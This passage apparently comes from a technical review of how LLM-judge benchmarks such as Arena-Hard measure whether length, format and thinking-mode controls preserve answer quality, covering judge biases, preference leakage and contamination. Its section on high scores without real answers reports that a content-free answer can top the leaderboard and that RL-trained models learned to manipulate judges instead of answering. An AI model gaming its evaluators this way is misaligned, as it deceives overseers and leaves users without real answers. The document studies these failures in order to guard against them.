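The calculation above uses the baseline design, in which the judge compares each version with the standard baseline. If the judge instead compares the two versions directly, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend, a score of 50% means no change, and with a 2-point margin the researcher has to rule out scores of 48% and below.

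Comparing the retrained model directly with the original takes two judgments per prompt, while comparing each of them with o3-mini takes four. The direct comparison also shows a loss more clearly when the model's score against o3-mini is far from 50%. Suppose the original wins 13% of comparisons with o3-mini, and retraining lowers its strength by 0.2 in log-odds. Its score against o3-mini would fall by only about 2 points, but the retrained model would score 45% against the original, 5 points below the 50% expected if nothing had changed. Scores near 13% also vary less from prompt to prompt, but not by enough to make up for the smaller drop.

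Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much information the baseline design loses. They called a prompt informative for two models if the judge gave the models different verdicts against the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, only 61% of prompts were informative when the baseline was o3-mini, which had the highest share of the 22 baselines, and 45% were informative when it was o3. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a researcher would need 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline, or 1,370 with o3. The share of informative prompts could be even lower for two versions of one model, because they often give similar answers.

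The baseline design also needs the judge's preferences to be transitive, without the cycles that the Bradley-Terry model rules out. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different quality and on 8.5% for three similar models.

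Violation rates vary widely in other studies. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, found violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found lower rates, from 0.8% to 4.1%, when four other judges evaluated summaries, but most of the violations came from a few documents, usually ones whose summaries differed only slightly in quality. Two versions of one model are likely to produce many answers that differ this little.

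Averaging over prompts removes much of the problem. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they compared overall win rates, but the size of the win rates was less consistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A 4-point error hardly matters for a leaderboard with large gaps, but it is twice the margin in the worked example. The error would probably be smaller for two versions of one model, because their answers have more in common, but none of these studies tested that.

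According to *TrustJudge* (2025), most inconsistencies in pairwise judging involve ties, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites an estimate of 85% to 90%. A judge may rate both the original and the modified version as tied with o3-mini, yet prefer the original when it compares the two directly. The direct design would record a loss on that prompt, but the baseline design would not.

Direct judging produces many close calls when the answers are similar, and Yorke's judge was least repeatable on close calls. Direct judging also isn't always more precise. If the direct scores vary as much from prompt to prompt as each version's scores against the baseline, direct judging gives a narrower interval only when the correlation between the two versions' baseline scores is below 0.5. The correlation could be higher than that if the two versions nearly always do well or badly on the same prompts.

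A direct score also doesn't measure how good either model is. A modified model that scores 50% against a poor original is just as poor. Other researchers can't place the result on a leaderboard. If a paper tests several settings of a control method against the original, ranking those settings against one another again requires assuming transitivity.

Judging the two versions' answers directly against each other is usually the better main test of a claim that ordinary answers did not get worse. Both versions' standard scores are still worth reporting because they show how strong the model was to begin with.

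The direct design also allows a simple check of the procedure with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. For the halving method, the researcher would generate a second set of answers from the original model and have the judge compare them with the first. The score should be close to 50%. If it is 47% and the interval excludes 50%, something other than the retraining is affecting the result, so a score of 47% for the retrained model would be no evidence of harm.

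## Can a model score higher without answering better?

It can. An instruction to write more raised one model's Arena-Hard score by 9 points, and answers with no useful content have scored as high as the best models on the leaderboard. In a controllability study, the main danger is an effect that changes the controlled model's score but not the original model's, because an effect on both largely cancels out when the two scores are compared.

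### Longer answers and more formatting

Li and colleagues tried to raise three models' scores on v0.1 using only instructions about style. Each model answered the prompts both normally and with each of four one-sentence instructions: give as much detail as possible, use as much markdown (the code that produces headings, bold text and lists) as possible, never use markdown, or be chatty. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers. Each cell below gives the score without style control, then the score with it.

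| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 / 41.7 | 78.6 / 75.5 | 23.1 / 33.2 |
| More detail | 53.5 / 39.8 | 80.0 / 71.2 | 25.6 / 28.9 |
| More markdown | 44.9 / 34.9 | 74.5 / 69.3 | 22.0 / 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 / 39.9 | 61.7 / 62.5 | 18.0 / 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 / 39.5 | 68.2 / 61.5 | 17.1 / 27.3 |

When Llama was instructed to give more detail, its average answer grew from 606 to 834 tokens and its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the normal one. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled score by manipulating length or markdown.

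The table gives some support for this, since no instruction raised any model's adjusted score. But four short instructions are a weak test. Training could produce a style that raises scores more than any style a model adopts on request. The adjustment also covers only length, headings, bold text and lists, not tables, tone or the order in which an answer presents its points.

Style control may also have overcorrected. All three models' adjusted scores fell when they gave more detail, although some of that detail was presumably useful. The experiment included no human votes, so we can't tell whether Llama's unadjusted gain of 9 points or its adjusted loss of 2 is closer to how readers would rate the change.

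The "no markdown" row is the most relevant to format control. Llama lost 7 points without style control and 1.8 with it, so most of its loss seems to come from the judge scoring longer, formatted answers higher. Gemini lost 16.9 points without style control and 13 with it. Either the instruction made Gemini's answers worse, or the judge penalized something that the four style features don't measure.

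Gemini largely failed to follow the instruction. It still used 0.92 pieces of bold text per 100 tokens, compared with 1.35 normally, and nearly as many lists as before. Llama, by contrast, cut its bold text by more than 80%. A researcher who looked only at the scores would see that Gemini's answers scored lower with the judge, but not that the control had largely failed.

The direction of length bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama and the judges labelled Pro and Flash, presumably Google's Gemini models, favored the longer answer, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges usually preferred the longer one.

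For the method that halves answers on request, a judge that favors longer answers would therefore make the halved answers look worse than they are. Claude as the judge might make them look slightly better than they are. Such biases also affect ordinary answers if retraining has accidentally changed their length, so a paper should report average length alongside the score. Style control reduces the bias toward longer answers but can overcorrect and make shorter answers look too good.

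### Tone and factual errors

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges give more weight to an answer's style than to its correctness. The researchers applied each of four changes to all the v0.1 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and GPT-4o mini judged the altered answers. The last column below applies each loss in score to a hypothetical starting score of 40%.

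| Change to every answer | Relative loss of score | 40% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% | 37% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 35% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% | 15% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | 2% |

The gap is striking, but the changes are not equally large. Sarcasm affects every sentence, whereas the factual change affects one claim in an otherwise correct answer. Many users would also reject an obnoxious answer. The compressed answers were supposed to keep every factual claim, but a model compressed them and may have dropped some, and text that is as short as possible can be hard to follow. GPT-4o mini is also a weaker judge than the standard one and may have missed some of the errors.

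Even so, a wrong fact can matter more than anything else in an answer. If a database command deletes the wrong table, a polite explanation doesn't make up for that. A 13% loss seems small when every answer contains an important error.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate each answer's style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across models, style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the results from the altered answers, because a judge may rate an answer's style higher after deciding that the answer is better. The correlation therefore doesn't show that style caused the verdict. Feuer and colleagues had also rewritten the judge's instructions to ask for these ratings.

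The training results are harder to dismiss. They compare three models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

| Training data before DPO | Arena-Hard score | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
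| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled while its world knowledge fell slightly. Its answers may still have become more useful in ways that knowledge tests can't measure. But the three models' gains on Arena-Hard were far larger than any improvement in their instruction following. Feuer and colleagues describe the style of their top-scoring model, which outranked a version of GPT-4, as verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

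Feuer and colleagues also report that Arena-Hard's scores for eight leading models correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench's. The LiveBench paper reports a correlation of 0.88. The 0.51 may be lower partly because correlations tend to fall when the models compared are close in quality, as top models are.

This is consistent with the result on padding, because style control doesn't adjust for tone. Together, the two papers suggest that simple padding does little to raise the adjusted score, but a pleasant tone can still raise it.

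In a controllability study, the judge may overestimate the loss of quality when a method changes tone on purpose, and underestimate it when a method introduces factual errors but leaves the tone alone. Underestimating the loss is more dangerous, because the paper would then report that quality was preserved. Mathematics problems and factual questions with an answer key would help detect such errors.

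### Judges that favor their own family

LLM judges may favor answers from their own developer's models. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-4-Turbo's ranking with the ranking from visitors' votes on hard prompts. Five OpenAI models ranked 0.6 places higher on average under GPT-4-Turbo than they did with voters, and four Claude models ranked 1 place lower. (The paper prints 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divided the total by five.)

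As a remedy, they combined the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The OpenAI models then ranked 0.4 places too low on average and the Claude models 0.5 too high. The combined ranking is more balanced but not more accurate for these nine models. Their ranks were off by a total of 8 places with both judges, compared with 7 with GPT-4-Turbo alone. Claude 2.1 moved from one place too low to three too high.

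Across all 20 models in the validation, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini together had a Spearman correlation of 96.5% with the voters' ranking, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4-Turbo alone and 95.2% for Gemini alone. Two judges are worth using if the budget allows, but the gain over Gemini alone was small.

Self-preference should mostly cancel out when a researcher compares two versions of one model, but it can still matter if the method being tested trains on another model's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), written by a different group from Arena-Hard's developers, studies what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data.

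In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of a small "student" model were then trained on each set of answers, and the three larger models judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard.

For a pair of judges A and B, let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and $m_A$ the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. With $w_{BB}$ and $m_B$ defined in the same way, the leakage score is

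$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-m_A}{m_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-m_B}{m_B}\right)$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%. Both averages are 50%, so the leakage score is 20%. In a symmetrical case like this, the score equals the gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score was 28.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which could mean one judge gave a student 64% and the other 36%. It was 13.1% for Llama and Gemini, but −1.5% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B. Leakage can therefore be very large, but it doesn't affect every pair of judges.

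The table shows how the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini changed when the judge was less closely related to the model that generated the data.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 17.8–18.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% |

The score also depended on the training method. It was 7.7% when the larger models only chose the better of two answers for DPO, and −4.2% when the student saw four example answers in its prompt but was not trained on them.

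The judges mostly couldn't identify their own students' answers, so their preference for those answers probably didn't depend on identifying them. A small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, which suggests the students had picked up recognizable habits. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

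Suppose a researcher trains a model on thousands of short answers written by GPT-4.1, then uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. The retrained model may gain an advantage that the original doesn't have, which could hide a real loss of quality. Conversely, if the original learned from GPT-4.1's answers and the retraining replaced those habits with another model's, the retrained version would score too low. Using a judge from a different family reduces the risk. Methods that change only the prompt or the model's activations largely avoid the problem because they don't train the model on any answers.

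### Training on the same kind of prompts

A model can also score higher on Arena-Hard because its training data resemble the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, varying only how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to the 500 v0.1 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

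| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena-style prompts.

That may be true, but MMLU scores can't confirm it. In the Tülu experiment described earlier, MMLU scores barely changed while open-ended answers changed a great deal. The Arena data may have taught the model to write better answers to difficult requests in general. A better check would have used open-ended prompts from another source, such as WildChat.

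In a controllability study, the retrained model's training data may include Arena-style examples that the original model's did not. This would raise the retrained model's score and could hide damage from the control method. The fairest comparison is with a third model, trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps but without the control feature. For example, if the halving method's training data include Arena prompts, the third model would be trained on full-length answers to those prompts.

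Singh and colleagues mainly criticize Chatbot Arena itself, arguing that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the site's data, and that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

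LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any company may test several versions and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions raises a rating by only about 11 Elo points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional and to be clearer about which models it had retired.

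One disagreement is mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena objects to a claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and says the correct figure is 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give a similar figure, 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. They give another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, for a total of 38.6%.

LMArena also objects, fairly, that the experiment on training data used Arena-Hard and an LLM judge, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues justified the substitution by citing Arena-Hard's 98.6% agreement with human rankings, but agreement across many different models is weak evidence that the benchmark would match human judgments of changes to a single model. Controllability studies that cite the 98.6% figure have the same problem.

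If private testing distorted Chatbot Arena's ranking, then agreement with that ranking is weaker evidence that Arena-Hard measures quality. Researchers can also inflate a score on Arena-Hard itself by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose someone trains five equally good versions of a controlled model, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, enough to hide most of a 2-point loss. New votes can correct this error on Chatbot Arena, but Arena-Hard's prompts are fixed. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing a version using other prompts and running Arena-Hard only on that one.

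### High scores without real answers

In the most extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) submitted the same content-free answer to all 500 prompts of v0.1. The answer, which they designed without using the benchmark's prompts, scored 83.0%, compared with 82.6% for the best verified model at the time.

Correcting for length didn't help on AlpacaEval. It raised the content-free answer's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the answer was short. Adjusting for style depends on the judge having assessed the content, which it hadn't done in this case.

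An honest researcher wouldn't submit such an answer, and anyone who read two or three of the outputs would notice. More worryingly, a model can learn to mislead judges during training without anyone intending it, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

Researchers trained small models by reinforcement learning, using an LLM judge's ratings as the reward, and then had a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, evaluate the results. When the training judge gave ratings without reasoning first, its ratings of the models kept rising, but the stronger judge's ratings eventually fell. This is called reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing better at the task.

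When the training judges reasoned before rating, the stronger judge's ratings rose too. But Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the models trained this way and found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of properly answering the request.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, although the training had used neither. The table shows two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model that had scored only 21.3% on v0.1. One learned from a judge that rated single answers and the other from a judge that compared pairs. Each cell gives the score without style control, then the score with it.

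| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-answer judge | 34.4 / 39.1 | 85.6 / 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise judge | 97.2 / 86.2 | 99.2 / 90.8 |
| o3 | 80.8 / 86.8 | 89.3 / 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 70.1 / 55.9 | 88.8 / 85.2 |

Style control raised the other version's scores and lowered the pairwise version's, but the pairwise version still scored almost level with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025. gpt-oss-120b failed to detect manipulative answers even when Liu and colleagues added a warning about them to its instructions.

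This doesn't happen in every training run. Two other small models trained with single-answer judges did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and the strategy tended to appear only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a short run might avoid it. Adding a second judge may not prevent it, since both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave the manipulative answers high marks. Both are OpenAI models, though, so a judge from another company might have done better.

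If the halving method uses an LLM judge's ratings as a training reward, this problem would favor the retrained model over the original. Having the judge compare the two models directly wouldn't help, because it could prefer the manipulative answers there too. Tests that a program can score are useful, since a model that avoids answering would probably do badly on school mathematics. Researchers should also read a random sample of the answers, especially if the score has risen more than the method can explain.

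## Do methods that control length, format or thinking mode keep answer quality?

The best results so far are for length. Training a small model with a method called QGLAS shortened its answers by about a third and lowered its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts by less than a point. Training on format rules that a program can check lowered a larger model's scores more, by 7 points on hard prompts and 9 on creative writing. Turning a model's thinking off lowered its score by only one point, but that model's scores were so high that even a substantial loss would have looked small.

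### How QGLAS shortens answers

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* deals with a side effect of reinforcement learning. Models often write longer and longer answers as they train, partly because longer answers tend to earn higher rewards. The model writes 16 answers to each training prompt, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

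The obvious remedy is to lower the reward for long answers. GR³, a method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), divides each reward $r$ by a number that grows with length:

$$\hat r=\frac{r}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length, $\bar L$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This can make training favor the worse answer. Suppose a group has only two answers, one of 600 words that scores 0.62 and one of 200 words that scores 0.58. On quality alone, the long answer is above the average. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the rewards become 0.43 and 0.50, so the long answer falls below the average and training makes it less likely.

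The QGLAS paper checked how often this happens by applying GR³ to stored training answers. With graded rewards, 11.7% of answers switched from above average to below it or the reverse. Converting the same rewards to pass or fail reduced this to 0.3%. Open-ended answers rarely have a clear pass mark, so methods that work well for mathematics may not carry over to them.

QGLAS brings in length only after it has calculated the advantages:

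1. Calculate every answer's advantage from its quality score alone.
2. Find the average length of the answers with positive advantages.
3. Give a bonus to each of these good answers that is shorter than that average.
4. Make the bonuses larger when the good answers have similar scores, and smaller when some are clearly better than others.

The new advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda h_i$$

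where $\lambda$ is the strength for the group and $h_i$ runs from 0 to 1. If the good answers average 400 words, one of 360 words is 10% shorter and has an $h$ of 0.2. Any good answer of 200 words or fewer has an $h$ of 1. A poor answer gets no bonus however short it is, and a good long answer loses nothing.

Length can still outweigh a small difference in quality. With the main reward model, the ranking reversed in 3.5% of pairs of good answers. The share was 12.3% among the fifth of pairs with the closest scores and zero among the fifth with scores furthest apart.

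The control is limited, because a developer sets its strength before training and a user can't ask for a particular length. But it does shorten output. As the developers raised the strength in six steps, Qwen3-4B's average output fell steadily from 3,629 to 2,274 tokens, compared with 4,207 after training on quality alone.

### Did QGLAS keep quality?

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with quality rewards alone, with QGLAS, with GR³ and with Group Relative Length Control (GRLC). GRLC, which comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), adjusts the reward according to how short an answer and its reasoning are compared with others in the group, and adds a bonus for the shortest if its quality is in the top fifth. NVIDIA reported that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

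The researchers ran the training for each method three times, with different random seeds. They chose settings at which the three length methods all produced about a third less text than quality-only training, then tested the models on v2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each result below gives the standard score, then the score that Arena-Hard's software adjusts for length.

| Training | Tokens, hard prompts | Score, hard prompts | Tokens, creative writing | Score, creative writing |
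|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6,823 | 15.6 / 15.0 | 2,004 | 16.5 / 18.9 |
| Quality only | 7,149 | 21.0 / 16.6 | 2,638 | 48.2 / 46.2 |
| QGLAS | 5,379 | 20.4 / 17.3 | 1,723 | 50.5 / 48.3 |
| GR³ | 5,296 | 17.1 / 14.1 | 1,774 | 45.5 / 44.5 |
| GRLC | 5,447 | 20.1 / 16.9 | 1,668 | 42.5 / 41.2 |

On hard prompts, QGLAS scores 0.6 points below quality-only training before the length adjustment and 0.7 points above it afterwards. Length control is especially hard to evaluate because the judge rewards longer answers, while the method shortens them. As with the halved answers in the earlier example, the two scores measure different things. The standard, unadjusted score is the better test of a claim that users lose nothing, and a loss of only 0.6 points is encouraging given the judge's bias.

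Quality-only training improved the standard score on hard prompts by 5.4 points, but the adjusted score by only 1.6. Much of the quality gain that QGLAS was supposed to preserve there may therefore have come from longer answers. The gain on creative writing is much more solid, at 27 points even after adjustment.

In all three runs, scores fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points on hard prompts and rose by 2.1 to 2.4 points on creative writing. The published intervals for the adjusted scores are roughly ±1.4 points on hard prompts and ±2.5 on creative writing, and the researchers rightly don't call these differences significant. They also didn't set a non-inferiority margin, so the results suggest that little was lost but don't formally rule out a larger loss.

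The paper's headline figures are more favorable, with QGLAS retaining 102.0% of the quality gain on Qwen3-4B and 98.4% on GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model. To calculate them, the paper averages the two Arena-Hard scores with the score on IFBench, which tests checkable constraints, then divides QGLAS's improvement over the original model by that of quality-only training. On Qwen3-4B, creative writing accounts for 91% of the total improvement, so the 102.0% mostly reflects creative writing. On hard prompts alone, QGLAS retained 88%.

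The average also hides a drop in GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score, from 53.0 to 40.1 with quality-only training and slightly further, to 39.0, with QGLAS. Most of the drop came from the quality reward, so it isn't a fair criticism of QGLAS. But a developer who applied the whole procedure would have a model that follows constraints much less well than the original. The choice of reward seems to matter. When an LLM judge scored Qwen3-4B's training answers against a checklist, the model's IFBench score rose from 29.2 to 33.1, and to 33.4 with QGLAS.

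A second judge, Qwen3.5-397B, ranked the four training methods in the same order as GPT-4.1 did on both prompt sets, although its creative writing scores were about 10 to 12 points higher. It scored QGLAS 0.2 points below quality-only training on hard prompts and 0.6 points above it on creative writing.

The case that QGLAS beats the rival methods is stronger. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with only one training run per method, QGLAS lost 0.9 points on hard prompts, while GR³ lost 10.2 and GRLC 11.1. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS and GRLC are almost level on hard prompts, and GRLC scored higher in one of the three runs. But when GPT-4.1 compared the QGLAS and GRLC models' answers directly, QGLAS won 55.1% on hard prompts and 70.1% on creative writing. The Bradley-Terry model would predict only 50.4% and 58% from their scores against the standard baselines.

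The researchers compared QGLAS directly with GR³ and GRLC, but not with quality-only training, which would have been the best test of whether shortening the output lowered answer quality.

Stronger settings did reduce quality. When QGLAS cut output by 46%, Qwen3-4B's creative writing score fell to 43.6 and the model retained only 74% of the average gain. The reported lengths include the model's thinking as well as its answers, so they help estimate computing costs but don't show how much less a user has to read.

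### GR³'s own results

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports no loss from GR³. The table shows its results for two Qwen3 models with thinking turned off.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
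| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Qwen3-8B, GR³ produced answers half as long as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with a slightly higher score. This result is hard to reconcile with the QGLAS experiments, in which GR³ lost 4 points on hard prompts at a similar penalty strength.

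One likely reason is that the models in the QGLAS experiments reasoned at length before answering, so a length penalty also discouraged reasoning that hard problems may need, whereas the models in the GR³ experiments had only padding and content to cut. Another likely reason is where the scores fall on the scale, since differences shrink as scores approach 100%. The scores suggest that the GR³ experiments used v0.1.

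The training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, as did Arena-Hard's prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed experimentally that training on Chatbot Arena data can greatly raise Arena-Hard scores. This makes the rise from 66.6 to 85.9 less impressive, but the comparison between GR³ and ordinary reinforcement learning is still fair because both used the same prompts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 6, while making its answers more than twice as long. Judged by Arena-Hard alone, the longer answers would have looked like a large improvement. AlpacaEval has a length-adjusted version, which would explain the conflict between the two scores if the researchers used it.

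### Length limits that the user sets

None of these methods shortens an answer on request, as the halving method would. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests one that does, without retraining the model. The model first tries to write an answer within a word limit. A program counts the words and, if the answer is too long, sends the model the number of words to remove. The program then accepts or rejects the new version based on its length and the model's comparison of the two versions. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts.

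The test added a maximum length to AlpacaEval prompts and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4's win rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0%, but this rate depends on both length control and answer quality. The last column below roughly separates the two by dividing the win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Answers within the limit | Win rate | Wins among answers within the limit |
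|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.2% → 99.2% | 30.2% → 92.0% | 81% → 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5% → 100% | 57.0% → 65.3% | 62% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% → 99.8% | 76.5% → 83.5% | 83% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% → 99.8% | 71.6% → 76.7% | 78% → 77% |

Most of the improvement came from meeting the limit. Among answers that met it, quality hardly changed for three of the four models. This split isn't exact, because more prompts count in the second figure than in the first, and the extra ones may be harder to answer briefly. But it supports a reasonable version of the quality claim, that the method makes answers fit without making them worse. Automatically failing long answers makes sense for users with a strict limit, but a paper should also report compliance and quality separately.

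### Format constraints

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*QUBRIC*, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways, one of which rewards the model only for meeting constraints that a program can check. Their own method, also called QUBRIC, aims to improve content rather than format control. The comparison shows how each kind of reward affects both content quality and format control.

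QUBRIC prepares its training data in four steps:

1. Strong "teacher" models answer a broad question, and a language model extracts the main points from their answers.
2. A language model rewrites the question as a specific scenario that depends on one or two of those points. A vague question about machine learning for trading becomes one about a trader whose model was 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading.
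3. A language model compares a teacher's answer with one from the model in training, and writes a checklist of what a good answer needs.
4. A filter keeps the questions on which the model currently passes 20% to 50% of the checks.

During training, an LLM judge marks each checklist item as met or not met. The reward is a weighted share of the items met, and it includes some general checks on safety, accuracy and formatting.

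The rewriting step needs the teachers' points to work. Without them, a language model narrowed a question about safe testosterone levels to one asking for a figure from a particular medical guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six checks, so the model had nothing to learn from. With the teachers' points, the question became a case about an athlete's test results, and 10 of 13 checks separated better answers from worse ones.

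The table includes MultiChallenge, a test of conversations with several turns.

| Training | IFEval | MultiChallenge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 40.2 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Program-checked constraints | 89.4 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Checklists for the original questions | 80.4 | 44.5 | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| QUBRIC | 82.3 | 44.5 | 76.5 | 58.9 |

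Program-checked training improved compliance by 5.4 points but lowered both Arena-Hard scores. The Tülu experiment, by a different research group using a smaller model, showed the same pattern. The model here also gained 5.2 points on MultiChallenge, so it did not get worse at everything.

QUBRIC had the opposite effect. It improved open-ended answers but lowered the model's IFEval score by 1.7 points, or about 9 of the benchmark's 541 prompts. The drop is small but probably real, because every checklist-trained version of the model in the paper scored below the original model's 84.0, including four that left out or simplified part of the method.

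These results show that training on one kind of reward doesn't protect the other ability, and sometimes harms it, but they don't show that format control and good answers are incompatible. Zhang and colleagues didn't test combining program-checked constraints with QUBRIC's checklists, which would be the natural next experiment. The practical lesson for someone training a model to obey format rules is to include open-ended quality in the reward and test it afterwards.

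The size of QUBRIC's improvement is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge for several of the main tests, was later withdrawn, so Zhang and colleagues ran further tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the new judge, the starting model's creative writing score fell from 51.6 to 34.4, and QUBRIC's gain shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 points on hard prompts and from 7.3 to 5.1 on creative writing. A gain of 2.6 points could be noise in a single comparison of 500 prompts. But the gain also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used two other judges during training, and a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, improved by 4.8 points on hard prompts.

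Zhang and colleagues probably used a different baseline or judge, so their absolute scores shouldn't be compared with anyone else's. Their starting score of 71.0 on v2.0's hard prompts would put an older 32-billion-parameter model far ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 48.6 under the standard setup.

Uncontrolled length also lowered the Arena-Hard score in one of the paper's experiments. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model with an ordinary reward model, its answers grew so long that they exceeded the benchmark's limits, and it scored 25.8 on hard prompts. With a length penalty it scored 71.4, but its creative writing score of 42.3 was still well below the starting model's.

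### Thinking mode

Some models can either reason at length before answering or answer straight away. Turning thinking off saves time and money. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe how they built this switch into Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The larger models went through four stages:

1. The model learns to reason from worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and science.
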